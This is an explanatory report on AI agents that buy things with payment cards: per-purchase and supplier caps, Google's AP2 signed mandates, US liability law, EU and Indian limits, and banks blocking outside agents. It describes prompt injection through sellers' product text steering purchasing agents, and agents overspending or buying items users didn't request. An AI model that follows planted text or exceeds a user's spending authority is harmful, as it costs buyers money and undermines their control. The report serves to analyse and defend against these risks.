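The card's expiry date stops charges for software that everyone has forgotten, although the company may still owe money under the contract.

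### Ten permitted purchases

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, argues that limits on individual payments can fail to prevent problems that the payments cause together. Ten permitted purchases could leave a company dependent on one supplier, spread sensitive data across several services or create overlapping contracts.

Suppose an agent with a $100 monthly cap per subscription signs up ten teams, one at a time, for the same supplier's $90-a-month storage plan. The total is $10,800 a year, and all ten teams now keep their files with a supplier that nobody chose for the whole company. If the supplier doubles its prices, moving the files might cost more than paying the increase. The agent may not have split the purchase on purpose, because each team asked separately.

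A yearly limit of $5,000 per supplier would catch this case, because the fifth subscription brings the total to $5,400 and would need a person's approval. But the limit wouldn't catch ten cheap services that each receive a copy of the customer list. Thoughtworks recommends extra checks for new suppliers, long contracts and purchases that involve sensitive data, and says some irreversible actions may need a person's approval at any price.

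It also rejects requiring approval for every purchase, since that would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. Small purchases of well-defined digital services can go through under fixed caps. Deciding which of the other purchases matter is difficult, because much of what experienced employees know about a company's suppliers has never been written down.

### Employees and agents as buyers

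Purchase card rules rely partly on the employee's fear of getting caught. A cardholder who misuses the card can lose it, face discipline or be dismissed, and may have to repay the money. These threats can deter misuse even when audits are slow. GAO's 2017 report covered purchases made more than two years earlier, but the risk of punishment still gave employees a reason to follow the rules in 2014.

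An agent has no salary or career to lose, so the possibility of a future audit does nothing to prevent a bad purchase. The company can revoke the agent's card, but the longer it waits to check the spending, the more money it could lose. Ramp advises companies to name a person responsible for each agent's spending. That person then has a reason to watch the agent, but also needs the time to do it.

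The delay costs more with agents because they can buy faster than employees. An employee splitting a large order has to place each part separately, and will probably get tired or attract attention. Ramp warns that agents can make thousands of transactions before anyone starts work in the morning. An agent that repeats a mistaken $20 purchase every ten seconds spends $7,200 in an hour, on 360 purchases. If the issuer allows only five payments an hour, the agent spends $100 in that time. Few employees buy fast enough to need such a limit.

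Unlike an employee, an agent has no personal motive to misuse a card, although an attacker who controls it might. Agents should also do better on paperwork, the most common problem in the government audits, because software can save the request, the approval and the receipt automatically. Thoughtworks warns, however, that a model's explanation of a purchase is not a reliable record of what caused it. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the saved request and approval than to the agent's own account.

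### What finance chiefs would delegate

In a survey by PYMNTS Intelligence, the research arm of the outlet PYMNTS, 52% of chief financial officers said they would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to a company's available cash or the timing of its payments. Fewer than one in three would let AI move money between budgets. The survey summary lists no outside sponsor or sample size.

The difference between the two answers is unsurprising, since a person can reject a bad recommendation before it costs anything. But neither question covers buying goods with a capped card, which is less risky than giving an agent control over budgets. A finance chief could sensibly refuse to let an agent reallocate $1 million and still give it a card to buy a $180 chair.

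Ramp, which sells controls for agents, cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The survey found that 65% of companies running AI agents had at least one incident involving an agent in the previous year. Of those companies, 35% lost money directly, which is about 23% of all the companies running agents. The figures don't show how many of the losses came from purchases, so they are weak evidence about the risk of giving an agent a card.

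## Google's Agent Payments Protocol: a spending limit the buyer signs

A company can give its agent a card capped at $180 to buy one chair, but the shop never learns that the company wanted a chair. If the agent orders a $180 stool by mistake, the shop and the card issuer will accept the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records the buyer's terms in mandates, which the shop and the buyer's wallet check before any money moves.

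AP2 is a published set of rules that any company can build into its software. Google announced it in September 2025 and gave it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, in April 2026. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also announced version 0.2, which added support for payments an agent makes while the buyer is away.

### Open and closed mandates

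Version 0.2 changed the names of the mandates. Press coverage of the first version described Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, according to FARIGATE, a project that has built its own software for checking mandates. The new version has only a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how much it may pay and how.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent hasn't chosen yet, and a closed one covers a specific order and price. A buyer who is present approves the closed mandates herself, much as users of ChatGPT Wallet approve each purchase. A buyer who will be away approves open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones.

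AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary software must carry out all the checks, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else. A language model also must not control the screen where the buyer approves a mandate.

### Shoes for at most $120

Suppose on Monday a woman asks her agent to buy running shoes for at most $120 by Friday. The agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists the product codes for two acceptable colours in her size and allows the purchase of one pair from either of two shops. The Payment Mandate sets the $120 cap, names the same shops and gives Friday as the last day for payment. It also contains a reference to the Checkout Mandate, so nobody can use the Payment Mandate to pay for something else.

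She reads both mandates and approves them with her fingerprint, and her wallet signs them. Each mandate names her agent's key, so a thief who copies the mandates can't use them without that key.

On Tuesday the agent finds the shoes for $112. Tax of $8 and delivery of $9 bring the total to $129. The shop draws up the order and signs it, committing itself to the items and the total. The agent then signs a closed Payment Mandate for $129 and sends it, with the open one, to the credential provider, usually the buyer's digital wallet.

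The credential provider refuses because $129 is more than $120. It returns a signed error and doesn't release the payment token, so the shop has nothing to charge. The card network may make the same check. A well-built agent would have noticed that the price was over the limit, but the limit works even if the agent doesn't notice.

The signed refusal lets the agent try again with the same open mandates. On Thursday the price falls to $99, and the total with tax and delivery is $115. This time the credential provider releases a token. The agent sends it to the shop with the Checkout Mandates, and the shop checks that the order matches them. The shop's payment processor then checks that the token belongs to this order, and the agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

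| What the buyer wants | Where the term appears | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To pay at most $120 | Payment Mandate | The credential provider and, if involved, the card network |
| To pay by Friday | Payment Mandate | The same |
| One pair in her size | Checkout Mandate | The shop |
| One of two shops | Both mandates | The shop and the credential provider |
| Delivery by Friday | No standard field | Nobody |

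This division of work hides the cap from the shop, which receives only the Checkout Mandate. An agent that uses AP2 could still make the mistake of revealing the cap in conversation, as one agent in Project Deal did when it told every seller that it had up to $100 to spend. The shop's payment processor may also see the Payment Mandate, and AP2 lets a shop act as its own processor, so a shop could learn the cap that way too.

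The drawback is that only the shop checks the product, and it gains from the sale. If an attacker gets the agent to order the wrong shoes for $115, the credential provider sees an acceptable amount, an approved shop and a code that identifies the order but doesn't reveal its contents. An honest shop would refuse the order, but a dishonest one could ignore the mismatch and take the money. The mandates would later show that the buyer hadn't approved those shoes.

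### Tax, delivery and currency

AP2 applies the cap to the final payment amount, which includes tax and delivery. With delivery at $9 and the same tax rate, the shoes can cost at most $103.60. A buyer willing to pay $120 for the shoes alone has to sign a higher cap.

The order must also be in the same currency as the cap. A $120 cap rules out an order in euros, even one worth much less, because AP2 has no rule for converting currencies. If the shop charges in dollars, the cap works as usual, but it presumably doesn't count a fee that the buyer's bank adds later. A 3% foreign-transaction fee on a $118 order would bring the cost to $121.54.

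Software should write the cap as a whole number of cents, so $120 becomes 12000. AP2's documentation doesn't always follow this rule. One example has a maximum of 100.50, while another uses 20000 for an order of $199 shoes. If the agent's software wrote dollars and the wallet read cents, the $120 cap would become $1.20 and block nearly every order. The opposite mistake would raise the cap to $12,000.

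Unlike a card limit, the closed Payment Mandate covers only the agreed price. If it authorises $115 and the shop charges $119, it doesn't cover the extra $4, even though the total is under $120. AP2 requires the payment processor to check that the token fits the order, but doesn't explicitly require it to compare the two amounts.

### Several purchases

An open mandate normally covers one order. For repeat purchases, the buyer can add a schedule and a total budget, which, unlike a period cap, never resets. For example, she could let an agent buy coffee once a month for a year, for at most $30 each time and $300 in total. If every order costs $30, the budget runs out after ten months.

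The credential provider or the card network, whichever checks the Payment Mandate, has to keep the running total. AP2 doesn't specify how two wallets would share a total if the buyer lets the agent pay from either one.

AP2 also does not add up spending across separate mandates. A buyer with six unfinished errands, each with a $120 cap, could be charged up to $720. AP2 recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates, and that each mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The mandates in its examples last an hour. A period cap on the card itself would limit the total no matter how many mandates the buyer has signed.

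A manipulated agent might also try to use one mandate twice by signing two $115 orders at once. AP2 forbids this, but it relies mainly on the agent's own software to prevent it. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject the second order but don't have to. If none of them does, a buyer with a $120 cap could spend $230.

Ordinary software can prevent this by holding the agent's key and checking each order before signing it. A wallet that accepts each one-time mandate only once is safer, because it still works if someone takes over the agent's machine.

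### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved this text and that nobody has changed it since. AP2 allows two ways to sign. The buyer's wallet or a similar app can sign with the buyer's own credential, or the company behind the agent can sign after asking for the buyer's consent. In that second case, the shop and the credential provider have to trust the company, which must keep the key away from the agent.

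Neither arrangement proves that the buyer read the mandate carefully. The agent writes the draft, so if it misreads $120 as $210, a buyer in a hurry might approve the wrong cap. The standard fields don't include her original request, so if the agent lists the wrong shoe size and she doesn't notice, the signed record shows that she approved that size.

The shop's signature likewise proves only that the shop made the offer, and the shoes could still be fake. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes scams in which an agent told to buy one brand buys a convincing look-alike from a fake seller. The authorisation may be technically valid, although the user never intended that purchase. An allowlist of shops would stop many of these scams, but only if the buyer knows the shops on it.

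In *Poisoned Mandates*, Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera used planted text to steer purchasing agents in AP2's sample software. They criticize payment protocols for not treating sellers' product descriptions as text an attacker may control.

### A budget is not consent

The shoes might arrive the following Tuesday, after the race the buyer needed them for. The purchase would still comply with the mandate, because Friday was the deadline for payment and AP2 has no standard field for delivery.

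Developers can add new kinds of terms, such as a delivery date. A shop that doesn't recognise a term has to treat it as unmet, and can then ask the buyer to approve the order herself. This is safer than ignoring the term, but if few shops recognise it, the buyer will still have to approve most orders.

PYMNTS gives a more expensive example, in which a customer tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The agent can choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add insurance and split the trip into several charges, all within the budget. If it finds the same trip for $2,700 without refunds or $2,950 with a full refund, the refundable trip is cheaper on average when the chance of cancelling is above about 8.5%. The customer may have a good idea of that chance, but the agent can't infer it from the $3,000 budget.

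She could add a rule requiring refundable fares, but she would have to think of it before the agent went shopping. Some instructions also deliberately leave details open. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) contrasts a request for two concert tickets at up to $400 each with a request to repeat "my regular grocery order" every Sunday, which gives the agent some discretion to work out what the customer would want. A mandate can record the ticket request almost word for word, but someone has to decide what counts as a regular grocery order.

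American Express faces the same problem. It has announced a plan to protect customers from certain errors by registered agents, but the protection may not cover wishes that nobody can verify, such as "best" or "really nice", according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). The article also cites an August survey in which 60% of respondents worried about an agent overspending and 58% about it buying the wrong item. A signed cap addresses overspending much better than it addresses wrong purchases.

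### The criticism in Fortune

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026) is an essay by Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands. Stuff also published it, as *An AI agent spent your money* (2026). Luitel writes that AP2's records can show the user's limits and what each company saw, but objects that AP2 doesn't decide who bears a loss, how long companies must keep the records or how anyone can retrieve them later. Fortune's headline is harsher than the essay, calling the tracking "no help" when an agent buys something the user didn't approve.

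Google doesn't appear to have replied publicly. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges most of this, since it leaves dispute resolution and how evidence is stored and retrieved outside its scope. The documentation suggests that a card network could settle a dispute by comparing the signed Checkout Mandate with the purchase.

The missing rules on records could matter a good deal. Under AP2, the Checkout Mandate is supposed to come from the shop or the agent, but in a dispute the shop or the agent's company may be at fault. If the shop has deleted its copy and the agent's company is slow to answer, the buyer has little to show the network, so she would be wise to keep her own copy.

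Still, the headline goes too far. In Luitel's example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The order goes through because the user gave the agent access to a shopping account weeks earlier. Under AP2, the user would not have signed a mandate for this purchase, so a shop that required one would have refused the order.

AP2 can't help if the shop doesn't ask for a mandate. *AP2 Mandates* explains how AP2 works with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for orders between agents and shops. The mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them. An agent that logs in to an ordinary website and pays with a saved card bypasses them.

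### What has launched

AP2 is further along as a specification than as a service. Anyone can download the software and try the sample agents, which use simulated payment companies. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a FIDO working group is drawing partly on AP2 to develop specifications for purchases by agents.

Local rules may also delay purchases made when the buyer isn't present. Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert* reports that fully autonomous agents are not readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. A mandate signed on Monday for a purchase on Thursday may not meet that requirement.

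### What other designs let the buyer set

The other contribution to the FIDO working group is Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. It records the buyer's limits, and what the agent may do within them, in a signed form that banks, networks and shops can each check. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how buyers give consent, while Verifiable Intent provides evidence of that consent. Verifiable Intent can also work without AP2.

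Mastercard's payment service for agents, Agent Pay, is meant for tasks like watching ticket prices and buying seats within a set budget. Umoh points out in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree* that an agent could stay within its budget and still book a non-refundable flight for the wrong date. Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, told her that part of the answer is to bring people back into the process so that they can say no. This would prevent the wrong booking if the agent asked before paying and the person checked the date.

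Visa offers a competing set of tools called Intelligent Commerce, according to ABC Money. Visa also launched a Trusted Agent Protocol in late 2025. Bhorpe and colleagues report that this protocol, like AP2, restricts what a payment token can do.

American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, in October 2026. The customer approves terms such as the seller and the maximum budget before the agent receives a payment token. No shop or agent was using it at the time.

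Walmart's Agent Profiles, described earlier, let customers choose only between approving every order and setting one of three caps. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reported in October that the feature would launch in November. Walmart can enforce the cap on its own orders whichever card the agent uses, but the cap does not apply at other shops.

Walmart is also a partner in the Personal Agent Protocol, a planned standard from Meta and the AI company Sierra. The protocol lets customers choose between read-only access to an account and permission to make changes. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* lists payments and limits on specific actions only as possible later additions.

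The Legal Context Protocol comes closest to addressing the gap between a budget and consent. PYMNTS reports that it records the terms a seller offered and what the agent accepted, and pauses expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The record would show that the agent accepted a non-refundable fare, and a pause before payment would let the customer reject it.

A stop for unfamiliar purchases can also catch cheap mistakes that an approval threshold misses, such as a $30 order from a shop the buyer has never used. It takes more of the buyer's time, especially at first, when every shop is new. If 20 of an agent's first 30 purchases are unfamiliar and each review takes four minutes, the buyer spends 80 minutes reviewing them. Later there are fewer reviews, but the buyer still needs a price threshold for familiar shops, because a dishonest shop can use small orders to earn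 trust before cheating on a large one.

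## Who pays when an agent overspends

A signed record can show that an agent broke its principal's terms, but someone still has to bear the loss. Suppose a man tells his agent to spend at most $200 on a winter coat, and it pays $900 for one from a shop that doesn't take returns. In the United States, his rights depend on how the agent paid.

### Bank accounts and Regulation E

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits what a customer can lose through an unauthorised transfer. It covers debit card payments and most other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, gives the limit as $50 if the customer reports the transfer within two days of discovering it and $500 if they report it within 60 days. After that there is no limit. The bank has to prove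 that a disputed transfer was authorised. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, it can't charge the customer even the first $50 unless it has given them certain information in advance.

These limits help the man only if the $900 payment counts as unauthorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* requires that someone else started the transfer without actual authority and that the customer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, the customer is "fully liable" if such a person, for example a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority given.

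If the man gave his agent his debit card details or bank password, he will probably have to pay the whole $900. He would also struggle to show that he received no benefit, since he has the coat.

The account holder could object that the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. This probably wouldn't help him, because either he started the transfer himself, using the agent as a tool, or the company behind the agent started it with access he had given it.

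The customer would have a better argument that a payment was unauthorised if a prompt injection had made the agent send $900 to a thief, because he never gave the thief access and got nothing in return. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access from the customer through fraud or robbery. But a thief who only misleads the agent never obtains the card or password, so a court would have to decide whether the same protection applies. The Consumer Bankers Association also treats the case of a compromised agent as an open question.

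Telling the bank quickly can reduce the loss. Suppose an agent spends $900 of a man's money in nine payments of $100, and he notifies his bank after the fourth. He is liable for the first $400, but the other $500 can count as unauthorised. Switching off the agent in its own app doesn't notify the bank.

### Credit cards and the Truth in Lending Act

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. The limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", but the card issuer has to prove that they did.

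If a cardholder tells an agent to spend up to $200, the agent has actual authority to spend only that much. Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe, and a shop that receives valid card details from software the cardholder chose cannot know about the limit. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, this standard could cover an agent that exceeds its instructions, but the Consumer Bankers Association calls the question unclear at best.

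With a credit card, the man can also try to recover his money by disputing the purchase if he didn't accept the goods or the shop didn't deliver them as agreed. If the shop sends the wrong coat, he can dispute the charge even if the payment was authorised. If it sends what the agent ordered, his real complaint is about the agent. Mondaq warns that buyers who dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to describe it as a delivery problem, and that the shop usually bears the loss if they succeed.

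Card networks' own rules go beyond the law and reduce the cardholder's $50 to zero, but they too cover only unauthorised payments.

### Company transfers and UCC Article 4A

Suppose a company's agent orders the company's bank to send a supplier $900 instead of $200. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all 50 states have adopted in nearly the same form, governs commercial payment orders and wire transfers. According to Mondaq, a bank and its customer can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the order generally binds the company, even if nobody authorised it. An agent that has the code can complete the procedure, so the company would probably have to pay the $900.

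Article 4A also generally requires a bank to follow a customer's written restrictions on which payment orders it may accept. If the bank sends $900 on one order, a company that gave the bank a written limit of $200 per order therefore has a much better claim against it than a company that put the limit only in its agent's instructions.

| How the agent paid | The buyer's cost if the payment was authorised | The buyer's cost if it was unauthorised |
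| --- | --- | --- |
| Debit card or bank transfer (Regulation E) | $900 | $50 if he reports it within two days |
| Credit card (Truth in Lending Act) | $900, unless he wins a dispute about the goods | At most $50 |
| Company transfer (UCC Article 4A) | $900 | Usually $900 if the bank followed the agreed procedure |

### Why a hard limit protects the buyer better

A bank doesn't know what a customer told their agent. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent logging in with the customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank's systems. It has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and its actions aren't recorded separately. The law leaves most of the risk with the customer, who chose the agent and gave it access.

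Without a cap on the card, the issuer doesn't know how much the agent is allowed to spend. If the card has a $200 cap, the issuer declines a $900 payment, and nobody has to argue later about what the agent was allowed to do.

Even a strong legal case is worth less than this cap. Suppose the agent paid with an uncapped debit card, and the man has an 80% chance of convincing his bank that the payment was unauthorised. He loses $50 if he succeeds and $900 if he fails, so his expected loss is

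0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $900 = $220

If a user caps his agent's spending at $200, that is the most he can lose, even if the agent buys something useless. But the cap protects him only if the agent can't also access his main account.

### What the banks' new terms add

Wells Fargo made customers responsible for their authorised representatives' actions before it mentioned AI agents. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treats everything a representative does as authorised, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend". *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announces that from 24 November the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer.

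The new terms also require customers to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did and show it to the bank on request, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. The bank argues that it can't always see when customers withdraw permission, because they can do it outside its systems. Citi's new terms go further in one respect by making customers responsible even if an AI tool leaks their login details or someone hacks it.

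Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank can't use its terms to make consumers liable for more than Regulation E allows, or to remove their rights under the 1978 act. The new terms change little for the $900 coat, because Regulation E probably already makes the man liable. Citi's rule on hacked tools is more doubtful. A thief who steals a password from an AI company didn't get it from the customer, so the transfer may still be unauthorised. Wells Fargo may also be unable to demand proof from a customer who has already notified the bank, because Regulation E requires only that notice.

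### The buyer against the agent's company

If neither the bank nor the shop refunds him, the man could ask the company that supplied the agent to pay. According to Mondaq, this dispute is much less settled than the one between customer and bank. The statutes don't cover it, so a court would have to look at what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

An agent that spends $900 instead of $200 clearly breaches its user's instructions, although the company's terms may limit what it has to pay. Instructions that leave something out cause harder disputes. In Mondaq's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that he obviously wanted a connection he could catch, and the company could reply that he never set a minimum time. A mandate would establish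 which conditions he approved, but the two sides could still disagree about any he had assumed without stating.

The company might also have earned a commission on the coat. Agency law generally requires anyone who acts for another person to tell that person about such divided loyalties and get their consent. For example, an estate agent has to tell a home buyer if someone else is paying the agent. At a Consumer Bankers Association meeting in 2025, participants suggested that an AI agent with undisclosed loyalties could break the rules against deceptive practices. A company could also break those rules by hiding that its agent buys only from certain shops.

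Someone whose agent overspends probably can't cancel the purchase by arguing that no human agreed to it. Most U.S. states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms.

Even a good claim against the agent's company may not be worth pursuing. Suppose a buyer has a 50% chance of recovering the $700 his agent overspent, and the claim takes 15 hours of his time at $30 an hour. He would spend $450 worth of time to recover $350 on average. Buyers could share the work by joining a class action, but most online services use arbitration clauses that restrict class actions.

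The result might be different if the agent's company also provides the payment service. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that, under Regulation E, a company counts as a financial institution if it issues a means of access and agrees to provide electronic transfers. An AI company that gives customers its own payment card for their agents might therefore have some of a bank's duties, such as proving that a disputed payment was authorised.

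### Guidance in 2026

US officials have so far avoided saying who should pay. At a Senate hearing in November 2026, a nominee for a senior Treasury post declined to take a position, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had opposed exempting AI companies from liability, but that leaves open how a bank, a customer and an AI company should divide a $700 loss.

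Cross reports that a Senate bill introduced in October would make developers and operators liable when their agents cause hacking damage. An agent that overspends with a card its owner gave it hasn't hacked anything, so the bill would probably not help the owner. Cross also mentions a tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot had acted independently. That case involved a company's own chatbot misleading a customer, so it is only an indirect guide to who pays when a buyer's agent overspends.

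More direct rulings on who pays may follow. Financial lawyers said in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) that agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

### Small payments with fewer checks

US law mainly limits what customers can lose after an unauthorised payment. India and the European Union also set amounts below which a payment needs fewer checks.

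India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money directly between bank accounts. UPI Circle lets an account holder share the account with another person. The account holder can approve each payment or allow "full delegation", which works like a monthly allowance. AMLEGALS's *NPCI's UPI Circle Evolution* gives the full delegation limits as ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month. PhonePe, an Indian payments company, gives the same monthly limit for 2026, and Ujjivan Small Finance Bank's *A Complete Guide to UPI Circle and Delegated Transactions* confirms the per-payment limit.

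At 90 rupees to the dollar, these caps are about $56 and $167. A $900 payment would fail, and so would a $200 one. Three payments of the maximum size use up the month's allowance. Losses can still add up if nobody checks the account. According to Business Today's *BHIM introduces UPI Circle delegation for seniors, young users* (2025), a delegation can last up to five years. In that time, a secondary user could spend ₹900,000, or about $10,000.

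The scheme's designers had human helpers in mind. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, describes secondary users as people such as "trusted contacts", who confirm payments with the security features of their own devices. AMLEGALS stresses that their identity must be verifiable and their payments traceable. It is therefore unclear whether an AI agent could be a secondary user in its own right. In October 2025 NPCI, OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay announced a trial of UPI payments through ChatGPT, but the trial does not set a general rule for agents.

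The EU normally requires two separate proofs of identity for an online payment, such as a password and a phone. Its technical rules, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, let banks skip this check for online payments of up to €30, so an agent could buy a €6 cable without it. The bank must check again once the unchecked payments total more than €100 or number more than five in a row, depending on which limit it uses.

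Banks and payment companies with little fraud can skip the check on larger payments that their software classifies as low-risk, up to a limit. For online card payments, that limit rises as the fraud rate falls.

| Highest payment without the check | Highest permitted fraud rate | Ceiling × fraud rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents |

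The last column is the expected fraud loss on a payment at the ceiling. The approval-threshold formula similarly supports a higher threshold when the error rate is lower. India's caps use a simpler version of this logic. They limit the possible loss to a small amount but don't rise when a secondary user has a good record.

EU law also discourages banks from skipping too many checks. If a customer's bank doesn't require the two proofs and the payment is unauthorised, the customer doesn't bear the loss unless he acted fraudulently. This protects him more clearly from a thief than from his own agent, since the bank may argue that he authorised the agent to pay.

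Neither exemption mentions AI agents. The European Commission's June 2023 draft to replace the EU's main payment rules had no special provisions for agents either. An agent's purchase would have to fit the general rules on consent, which were written for a person who approves a payment or arranges it in advance.

### Why some US banks block outside agents

In October 2026, several large US banks and brokers stopped outside agents from moving customers' money, in effect setting the agents' spending limit to zero. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab block agents that log in with a customer's password, but still let approved services read balances. Bank of America also restricts agents and wants a person to approve money leaving an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). Morgan Stanley has started blocking agents too. Wells Fargo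 allows agents at the customer's risk, but reserves the right to block some.

The banks' main argument is that agents aren't secure. The Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, warns that a prompt injection could let a thief empty an account, and that agents don't resist such attacks nearly well enough. In Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*, Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, raises a different concern, that neither the firm nor the client can control the agent, and asks, "who's liable?"

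So far there is little evidence of losses. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money in the cases that prompted the restrictions. Some agents appeared to attempt things customers hadn't asked for. Schwab blocks only ten to twenty attempts a week, according to the National Law Review. But this evidence doesn't show how much customers would lose if agents became common, and the blocks may have prevented some losses.

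The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. US checking accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, and an agent could automatically move idle money to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. The Paypers reports that paying 3% on interest-free deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings.

A customer with $10,000 in a checking account could earn at least $320 more a year if an agent moved the money to an account that pays more interest. But if an attacker could use the agent to steal all of it, the extra interest would be worth the risk only if the chance of theft was below 3.2% a year. The customer could also move the money once by hand and get most of the benefit without giving an agent access to the account.

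The investor David Sacks argues that banks should support agents that customers choose to use. In The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he says most of the reported activity is customers sharing their passwords, which may break the banks' rules but isn't a cyberattack. He cites American Express, which lets customers connect their accounts to Muse and limit or withdraw its access. But he also calls read-only access a sensible interim step and wants banks to be careful about letting agents move money with a customer's password.

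The disagreement is therefore partly about how agents connect to banks. The National Law Review suggests that banks could offer an official connection with separate permissions and limits for each agent. A bank that knew about the man's $200 limit could then refuse the $900 payment without blocking the agent altogether. But several banks are building their own agents and may be slow to make outside ones equally useful. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is developing its own tool to move customers' idle cash.

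In August 2026, the CFPB submitted a proposed revision of the federal rule on access to customers' financial data for White House review. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review*, the agency has been reconsidering who may act as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access. If AI companies qualify as representatives, banks may have to let their agents read account data through an official connection. The rule probably wouldn't settle whether those agents may also move money.
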